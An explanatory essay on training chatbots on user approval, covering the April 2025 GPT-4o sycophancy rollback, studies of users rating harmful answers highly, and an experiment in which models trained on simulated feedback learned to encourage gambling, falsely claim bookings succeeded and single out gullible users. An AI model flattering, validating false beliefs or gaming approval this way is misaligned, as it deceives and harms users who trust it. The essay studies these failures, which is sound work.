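A chatbot can also be trained on what users write in their replies, rather than on whether they reply. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations and found that 26.5% of user messages refined a request or gave feedback on the last answer, while only 1.25% expressed praise. They had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's comment, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In a separate test on mathematics and other reasoning problems,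 where simulated users pointed out which step seemed wrong, this kind of training raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%.

A correction contains much more information than a heart reaction. "You forgot that I'm allergic to nuts" identifies the fault and implies the remedy. Training on corrections treats a long conversation full of such messages as a series of failures, whereas Chai's label would have counted it as a success. Jin and colleagues worked from stored conversations, so nobody yet knows how the method would behave in a live product that keeps retraining on its own users. The method also depends on users being right, because rejecting a true but unwelcome answer counts as feedback too. Jin and colleagues discard a rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, but that reward model takes the user's known preferences into account.

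## What went wrong in the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it flattered people. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then decided to release it partly because users in a live test liked it. The company published two accounts of the failure within days, and journalists later got more detail from current and former staff. All these accounts describe users' approval as a major cause, but nobody has published a test that separates it from the other possible causes.

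### From release to rollback

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and GPT-4o was the default model. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts, the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, and complaints followed right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it "has potential". In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an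 outline and hearing that her material was "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

In its second account, of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that when one user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised the user's clarity and self-trust. Someone with real delusions could have received the same praise.

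On Sunday 27 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying (quoted in Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow.

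### How a new reward could tip the balance

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not explain what that signal measured.

A new reward can weaken an old one without altering it, because it takes up a share of the total weight. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and the model drafts one honest answer and one flattering answer. In this invented example, the primary signal scores the honest answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. The thumbs signal scores them 0.40 and 0.90. If *w* is the share of the total weight that goes to thumbs, then:

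total reward = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × thumbs score

The honest answer wins as long as *w* stays below about 29%, and at 20% it still wins comfortably. Suppose that another training change, unrelated to thumbs, raises the flattering answer's primary score from 0.60 to 0.70. The honest answer still wins if that is the only change, but it loses if *w* is also raised to 20%.

| Change to the training | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
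|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs added at 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Other change only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, a lead as small as 0.02 can turn into a consistent behavior. OpenAI gives roughly this explanation, saying that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

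The example also shows why a company might want the thumbs signal. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, so a model trained on these clicks probably learns to avoid some real mistakes.

OpenAI had explained the fault a little differently in its first account, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Goldman's outline illustrates this. She might well have given the first compliment a thumbs-up, and that click would not have recorded the doubt she felt several compliments later.

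### What the reviewers knew

OpenAI checked new versions in four ways before launch. It ran offline evaluations, which score the model's answers to fixed sets of questions on things like mathematics, coding and personality. It ran safety tests, and those that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. It asked experienced staff to talk to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". It also ran a small A/B test.

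The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

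Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the numbers were good. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the same events, drawing on employees' accounts, and give the A/B test a larger role. Engineers had built many candidate versions, each made slightly differently, and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. When OpenAI tested these on users, one version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily.

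OpenAI had not always considered return visits important. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that colleagues used to ask why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language, but OpenAI released it anyway.

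The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Times places the channel before the launch without giving a date. If that order is right, the people who made the decision knew of a specific fault, rather than having only a vague feeling, but they had no measurement of it. A percentage gain in daily returns is easier to weigh against another percentage than against a colleague's opinion that the chatbot gushes.

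Return visits helped HH beat the other candidates, but nobody has reported that OpenAI rewarded the model for them during training, so this is not an example of a chatbot trained on retention. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". People often do return because ChatGPT is useful, but they may also return for the praise.

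### Was the A/B test wrong?

People in the test liked HH, but within two days of the release OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. The test may have been too short or too small to detect the irritation that builds up over many conversations. Or seeing other people's screenshots may have changed how users felt about their own compliments. A user who learns that ChatGPT also praised a soggy cereal café has reason to discount its praise of their novel.

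But the A/B test may have been accurate, since the people who complained were not a random sample of 500 million users. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said in a Reddit Q&A after the rollback that some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality while others found it off-putting. OpenAI has not published the test results or the ratings HH received while it was live, so outsiders can't tell whether most users disliked it.

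If most users did like HH, the episode looks worse for approval as a measure of quality. OpenAI withdrew the model because its users' clicks, even when read correctly, were a poor guide to whether the answers were good.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI reverted to a version from late March that staff called GG. Both of OpenAI's accounts describe the restored version as more balanced, which is true relative to HH. But Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates also covered GG, and *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima, reports that the March version "remained sycophantic". OpenAI could have gone further back, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

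The March version of GPT-4o was already sycophantic, which complicates OpenAI's explanation. The company's second account presents the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as new in the April update. If it was new, it explains at most why the April version was worse than the March version, and something else must have made the March version sycophantic.

OpenAI's two accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether training on thumbs feedback was new. The first describes this feedback as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, while the second describes a reward signal based on it that the update introduced. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be training on the feedback for the first time after collecting it for a couple of years. Both accounts could be accurate if earlier versions had learned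 from the feedback by some other method, but OpenAI did not describe one.

The Wall Street Journal's reporting suggests an earlier cause. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that OpenAI had shifted away from professionals' evaluations of the chatbot's answers towards one-click feedback from users. They write that this shift helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic and "significantly boosted engagement" on the internal dashboards that tracked daily active users. In its December 2025 coverage, the Journal calls the method "local user preference optimization".

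According to To Vima, people involved in the training told the Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own queries, then used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. The reporting doesn't give a date for each update and doesn't name GG as one of them. But it describes training on user preferences as a general practice with GPT-4o, which would fit with the model already flattering people in March.

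Asking a user to choose between two answers to the same message has an advantage over collecting thumbs-ups, because the user's good mood or an enjoyable topic can't favor one answer over the other. Either could have raised the number of thumbs-ups that Meta collected for its AI characters. But when the two answers differ only slightly and the user can't judge which is more accurate, they may choose the one with warmer wording.

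### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Researchers can measure how much people favour agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human choices between chatbot answers. They had a language model grade how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. The model's grades matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

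One collection, Chatbot Arena, is the closest to ChatGPT's side-by-side choices because its votes come from ordinary users on an open website. The preferred answer was more validating than its rival in 28.4% of comparisons, less validating in 19.8%, and equally validating in 51.8%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak, and that much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user is right.

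A weak lean is still enough to train on. Leaving out the ties, users chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time. A standard way to turn choices into a reward is to find scores that satisfy this equation:

P(users prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A preference of 59% corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 for the validating answer. A reward model that learned this would give the validating answer that lead in every such comparison, and a chatbot trained hard enough on that reward would learn to validate nearly every time, even though users preferred validation in only 59 cases out of 100. Something else in the reward has to counteract this, and in OpenAI's account the primary signal did so.

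This calculation attributes the choice to validation, but the two answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models and differ in other ways that may explain the choice.

The lean was much stronger in the cases that matter most here, where users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, as someone plainly in the wrong in a family quarrel might. For these claims, the gap on Chatbot Arena was 23.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 overall. In another collection, whose annotators came from five countries and worked on a project about diverse values, the same gap was slightly negative, at −2.3. So a liking for unearned agreement is not universal, and it seems to depend on who is choosing and what they think the choice is for.

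This evidence makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but doesn't test it. None of the three collections contains ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people may rate a single answer differently from how they choose between two.

### The system prompt and memory

While the rollback was under way, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison (2025) compared the old and new system prompts, which a well-known hacker had got ChatGPT to reveal. The old prompt told ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe" and adapt to the user's tone and preference. The new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

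Willison notes that OpenAI later confirmed the old prompt's phrase about the user's vibe did not cause the sycophancy, although the wording seems to invite it. Other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI credits the new prompt, a stopgap, with quickly reducing much of the harm. This shows that instructions can restrain a flattering model, but not that instructions had made the model flattering.

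ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use information stored from earlier conversations when it answers, may have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found that personal information about a user makes a range of other models more likely to agree inappropriately. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a chatbot to agree with an invented user, and sent them to 14 models with and without a profile of that user. Placing the profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A past conversation containing personal details also raised it, even when the details belonged to a different invented user, whereas a long stretch of impersonal text lowered it slightly. The increase therefore came from the personal material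 and not just from the added length.

ChatGPT's memory supplies similar material, so it may well have contributed to the flattery. But OpenAI's account of the repair mentions only a new prompt and a return to an older model. If replacing the model removed the worst of the flattery, the model was probably the main cause. Memory could still have mattered if the April training had made the updated model rely on it more heavily.

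The intended personality change may also have contributed. OpenAI wanted a more intuitive and supportive assistant, and it acknowledged that qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a version of this by training a small model with an automated judge, a second language model that scores answers against written criteria. When the criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. They had picked values that seemed likely to mislead a judge, so the result doesn't estimate the effect of friendly criteria in general. Still, it shows that a chatbot can become somewhat more sycophantic without any feedback from users.

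### Which cause did most of the damage?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in The New York Times that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI's own explanation is more cautious. The company called it an "early assessment", listed the thumbs reward as an example of the changes that may have contributed, and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

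OpenAI could settle this by retraining HH several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measuring how sycophantic each version is. It was well placed to do this because it normally tests changes separately before combining them, but it has not published such a comparison. It has said that each change looked beneficial individually. If those separate tests, like the launch tests, didn't measure sycophancy, a change could have looked beneficial and still made the model more sycophantic.

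On the published evidence, the best-supported explanation for the jump from GG to HH is that training gave too much weight to user approval. OpenAI, the Times and the Journal all give this explanation, but they are not independent sources, since the newspapers relied largely on people who had worked at the company. The explanation also has a plausible mechanism. The contributions of memory, fresher data and the intended personality are unknown.

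### One signal in two places

The review was flawed whatever the answer to that question. OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of clicks that had helped to train it, so that part of the review could miss problems caused by training on them.

Suppose training fails to remove one fault in five, and a separate test also misses one fault in five. If the two fail independently, one fault in 25 gets past both. If the test misses the same faults as the training, one in five still gets through.

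A live A/B test like this one can detect a chatbot that scores well on a reward model but does not please real people, as one did with Meta's twelfth character model. But if people approve of a chatbot for bad reasons, the test will not reveal the problem, and the more thoroughly training has exploited those reasons, the better the chatbot will do in the test.

Two of OpenAI's checks, offline evaluations and expert testing, did not rely on users' approval. The evaluations did not measure sycophancy. The testers noticed something wrong, but their objections could not stop a launch. OpenAI has since promised to let such objections block a launch.

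Public ridicule eventually exposed the fault, but people can only ridicule flattery they recognise. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said that week that the fuss had arisen because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", according to VentureBeat. A model that flattered more subtly could have passed the same A/B test without producing responses that users would screenshot and post. GG was less blatant than HH, and it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

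## Do users approve of answers that are bad for them?

Training chatbots on approval repeats the mistake of watch-time ranking only if people approve of answers that do them no good. Ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggest that they sometimes do, and that approval falls mainly when users notice the harm. In experiments, people preferred chatbots that took their side in a quarrel, although those chatbots' answers left them less willing to make amends. But enjoying a warm chatbot is not evidence of harm, and the people who fought to keep GPT-4o would object to being told they didn't know what was good for them.

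### Ratings of risky conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, looked for conversations in which Claude might lead users away from the truth or from their own values. They had a language model grade three risks from "none" to "severe". Reality distortion means that users end up with false beliefs, for instance because Claude agrees that their neighbours are spying on them. Value judgment distortion can arise when users let Claude make moral judgments for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Action distortion can arise when users leave personal decisions to Claude, including when they send its draft messages unchanged. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's.

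Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In the cases of reality distortion, Claude seldom made things up and more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed, usually at the user's request.

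To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of over 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations graded moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't merely a result of people rating chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

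Risky conversations don't always lead to harm. Someone who sends an apology that Claude wrote, for example, may be glad they did. The researchers therefore also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Approval was well below average when users had acted or made value judgments against their own values. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Most of these users kept believing them, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result.

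User approval reveals a harm only when the user notices it. A developer who counts clicks will learn about a message the user regrets, but will record a success when Claude convinces someone that the intelligence services are following them.

This contrast comes partly from how the researchers identified harm. They had only the transcripts, so they often relied on a user's expressed regret to identify actions that went against the user's values, and someone who has just expressed regret is likely to press thumbs-down. They identified false beliefs partly from remarks that satisfied users make, such as "you've opened my eyes". The ratings therefore show that users can approve of answers whose harm they haven't noticed, but not how often this happens in general.

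The ratings have other limits. Each one covers a whole conversation, so a user may give a thumbs-up for forty useful messages despite one bad one. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. All of them were Claude users who chose to leave a rating, which few people do. *Worth the Wait* (2026) reports that on another service, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 3.5% of 11,699 answers. The share of thumbs-ups there was 32 percentage points lower for stored answers that appeared all at once than for fresh answers that appeared gradually, after allowing for the model and the prompt, so users may be rating how an answer appears as well as what it says.

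### A reward model with no strong preference

Developers don't have to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to see whether it had the same preference as the users.

The researchers generated 3,600 conversations that invited a risky answer, for example by asking Claude to confirm a dubious claim, and kept the 360 that most reliably led to risky answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. A second model labelled every answer as risky or not, and the researchers picked the answer that the reward model scored highest from samples of different sizes.

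A larger sample makes it easier to tell whether a reward model favors risky answers, penalizes them or ignores risk. Suppose half of all answers are risky and the reward model picks from four. If risk doesn't affect its scores, it will pick a risky answer 50% of the time, whatever the sample size. If it always scores safe answers higher, it will pick a risky one only when all four are risky, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If it always scores risky answers higher, it will pick a risky one about 94% of the time.

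The real reward model behaved much like the indifferent one. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of risky ones. A trained reward model can therefore differ from raw user approval, and evidence that users favour an answer doesn't show that training will favour it too. The reward's other aims, such as honesty, may have offset the users' preference, though the test doesn't show why the reward model differed from raw approval.

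However, a reward that is indifferent to risky answers won't stop a chatbot that already gives them. If a developer added a thumbs signal that favoured such answers, as OpenAI may have done in April 2025, this reward would do little to counteract it. The result is also tentative. The prompts were artificial, and the model that labelled the answers sometimes treated nearly identical ones differently, which makes a real preference harder to detect.

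### Being told you are right

Claude's ratings don't show what people would have thought of a different answer. An experiment can assign the answers at random, as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) did with 2,405 Americans.

The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with them 51% of the time.

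In the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. Another 800 recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either justified or condemned what they had done. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Effect of a chatbot that took the user's side | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
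|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.5 to +2.0 points | +1.0 point |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.0 to −1.5 points | −0.5 points |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote to the other person. Half of those the chatbot had supported apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

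People nevertheless preferred the chatbot that took their side. They rated its answers 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted it more. In the live chats, they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants described the two chatbots as objective or fair about equally often, and users who believe they have had an honest second opinion have no reason to press thumbs-down.

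The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. In the live chats, the alternative was a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. The gap between the groups therefore reflects both flattery and condemnation, and it is hardly poor judgment to prefer a chatbot that flatters you to one that always condemns you. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as mild agreement. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their reply to a critic's letter in *Science*, they also accepted that no single human baseline is a perfect standard for how often a chatbot should agree.

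A second team, which included Cheng and Lee, did build a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose the other two to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

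People still prefer agreement when the comparison is fairer, but the harm is less certain. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after one conversation with the affirming chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the scolding, although the two teams measured different things.

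Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to use one of the three chatbots, or none, for three weeks. Those with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no different. If the difference in satisfaction is real, few users would attribute it to a chatbot they enjoyed, so it would be unlikely to affect their ratings of it.

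### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Companionship raises a slightly different question, because a chatbot can be affectionate without agreeing with everything. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. They created five versions of the same model using a steering vector, which adjusts a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and behaved as if it wanted a friendship.

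In the main trial, 2,028 people each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the friendlier versions with the colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100 unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | Difference over the month | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stable |
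| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Sadness grew, and the gap widened |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Declined, faster for the friendlier versions |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured only before and after |

A company that relied on ratings from the first conversation would have overestimated the appeal of friendliness by a factor of more than two and a half. It would still have picked a friendlier version if it had waited a month, because those versions remained more appealing. The best-liked version was only moderately friendly, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was slightly less friendly.

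As the weeks passed, people found the friendlier versions less engaging but seemed more attached to them, becoming sadder when conversations ended. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Individual ratings fluctuate, so some people would fit this description by chance, and the difference between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. When the friendlier chatbot was also used for personal and emotional conversations, it was about one more for every 11.

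Chatbot friendliness had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing after a month. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but this may be because talking about politics helped a little. The trials studied the general population, so they provide little evidence about people in crisis. For most people, the only downside of using a friendly chatbot for a month seems to have been spending time on something that did them no lasting good.

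### The case for taking users at their word

People don't have to justify a conversation by its effect on a wellbeing questionnaire. An adult may simply like talking to a warm chatbot, while knowing what it is. Calling that approval a mistake is paternalistic, because it replaces the user's idea of a good life with a researcher's. On this view, a thumbs-up should be taken at face value.

GPT-4o's defenders made this case forcefully. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers within days because of protests. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy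 models tomorrow* (2026), the company justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. That figure probably understates the demand, since only subscribers had regained access, and it still amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

Not all of their reasons were emotional. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or creative projects. Others objected to losing the choice. One user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who tells a child, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found a similar mixture in 61,846 posts that ran to March 2026, including doubts about whether the newer models were adequate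 replacements. Some users were building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Building a version takes far more effort than clicking, so it is better evidence of what someone wants.

These were campaigners, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show what most GPT-4o users thought. But the argument doesn't depend on their being a majority. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for most of 641 days, so its regular users had time to form a considered view, which can't easily be dismissed with evidence that first impressions are misleading.

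Attachment may explain why some users protested. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and Kirk and colleagues found people growing sadder about parting from chatbots they liked less. But it is unfair to treat every objection as a symptom of attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 45% of participants came to like the chatbot more as they came to want it more, about twice as many as showed signs of dependency, and we can't tell from a post on X which group its author belongs to.

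### Regret and later judgment

A better reply is to judge the answers by the users' own standards. The people who told Claude that they should have listened to their own intuition had followed its advice, seen the results and changed their minds themselves. Respecting their autonomy means respecting that later judgment too. A similar argument can be made about false beliefs. Someone who asks whether the neighbours are spying on them wants the truth, so a false "yes" defeats their purpose however much they like hearing it.

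Regret is an imperfect measure because people can regret sound advice that happened to turn out badly. It is also rarely visible. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of the conversations from December 2025, or about one in 5,500. The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to tell it that a message was badly received, but a developer can't wait for such reports.

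Asking people to rate an answer again later would catch some of what regret misses. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated 71 of their own chatbot conversations a second time. Some changed their ratings after trying the advice or checking it elsewhere, and the clearest change was in how much they trusted the answer. The study is too small to show how often a second rating would overturn the first. Later ratings also wouldn't always count against warmth, since Kirk's friendlier chatbots kept a small lead for the whole month and some long-standing GPT-4o users remained devoted to it. Later judgment is a reason to distrust approval collected the moment an answer appears, but not to disregard people who still value a chatbot after a year.

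Warmth can also be separated from agreement, at least in part. When Cheng and colleagues made replies friendlier and more informal, this did not affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply took their side did. A company could therefore make its chatbot warm without having it endorse everything a user has done. This would disappoint some users. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three of their chatbots the same instructions on tone, most people still chose the one that agreed with them. However, the editing that made one of the chatbots neutral may also have removed some of its sympathy.

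The objection from autonomy is a stronger defence of letting people choose their chatbot than of training on approval, because approval used in training also affects the answers other people get, including people asking whether they owe a friend an apology. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o and made GPT-5.2 the default, users lost that choice, but GPT-4o's supporters still influenced the models everyone else uses. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* quotes OpenAI as saying that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The feedback also led OpenAI to add more ways to customise ChatGPT's replies, so people who want warmth can choose it without choosing it for everyone else.

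## Does training on approval single out vulnerable users?

A chatbot runs the same model for everyone, but its answers depend on the text it receives, which may include a long conversation or stored notes about the user. If some users approve of harmful answers, and something in the text distinguishes them from other users, training on approval could teach the chatbot to give harmful answers to them and good ones to everyone else. Researchers have produced this result with simulated users, but not yet with feedback from real ones.

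### Why the average rewards a split

An invented example shows why training might favour treating a few people differently. Of 100 users who ask about a bad plan, 98 rate an honest answer 0.8 and a validating answer 0.4. The other two rate the honest answer 0.2 and the validating one 0.9.

| How the chatbot answers | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honestly, to everyone | 0.788 |
| With validation, to everyone | 0.410 |
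| Honestly to the 98, with validation to the two | 0.802 |

Training that maximises the average rating therefore favours the split. An A/B test against honesty for everyone would also show a small improvement. Looking at the two users separately would be even more misleading, because their ratings rise from 0.2 to 0.9, which looks like the chatbot's greatest success. Public complaints, which exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update, wouldn't help much either, because 98 users in 100 would have no bad replies to share.

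The chatbot has to recognise the two users, but it doesn't have to be certain. Validation gains 0.7 with one of them and loses 0.4 with anyone else. If *p* is the chance that a particular user is one of the two, validation raises the expected rating when:

0.7*p* > 0.4(1 − *p*)

Validation earns more approval on average than honesty once *p*, the probability that a user rewards validation, passes about 36%. That is a high threshold when only 2% of users do. Suppose 60% of them ask for reassurance in their first message, but so do 10% of other users. Someone who asks for reassurance then has only an 11% chance of being in the 2%, so honesty still earns more approval on average. A useful cue would have to be at least 28 times as common among users who reward validation as among the rest.

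### The experiment

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user approval would lead a chatbot to single out vulnerable users. They call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can win that user's approval by harmful means. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small public model from Meta that had already received safety training. They trained it separately in four settings.

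| Setting | Simulated situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user has a problem such as gambling and wants encouragement to continue | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks |
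| Politics | The user's question reveals a political leaning | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as it expected the user would. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the model learned from both groups before the next round. When every user was gameable, the model was behaving harmfully within a few rounds.

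Not everyone who confides in a chatbot about gambling wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. Each user came with notes, presented as the chatbot's memory, on things like age, job, history and character. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

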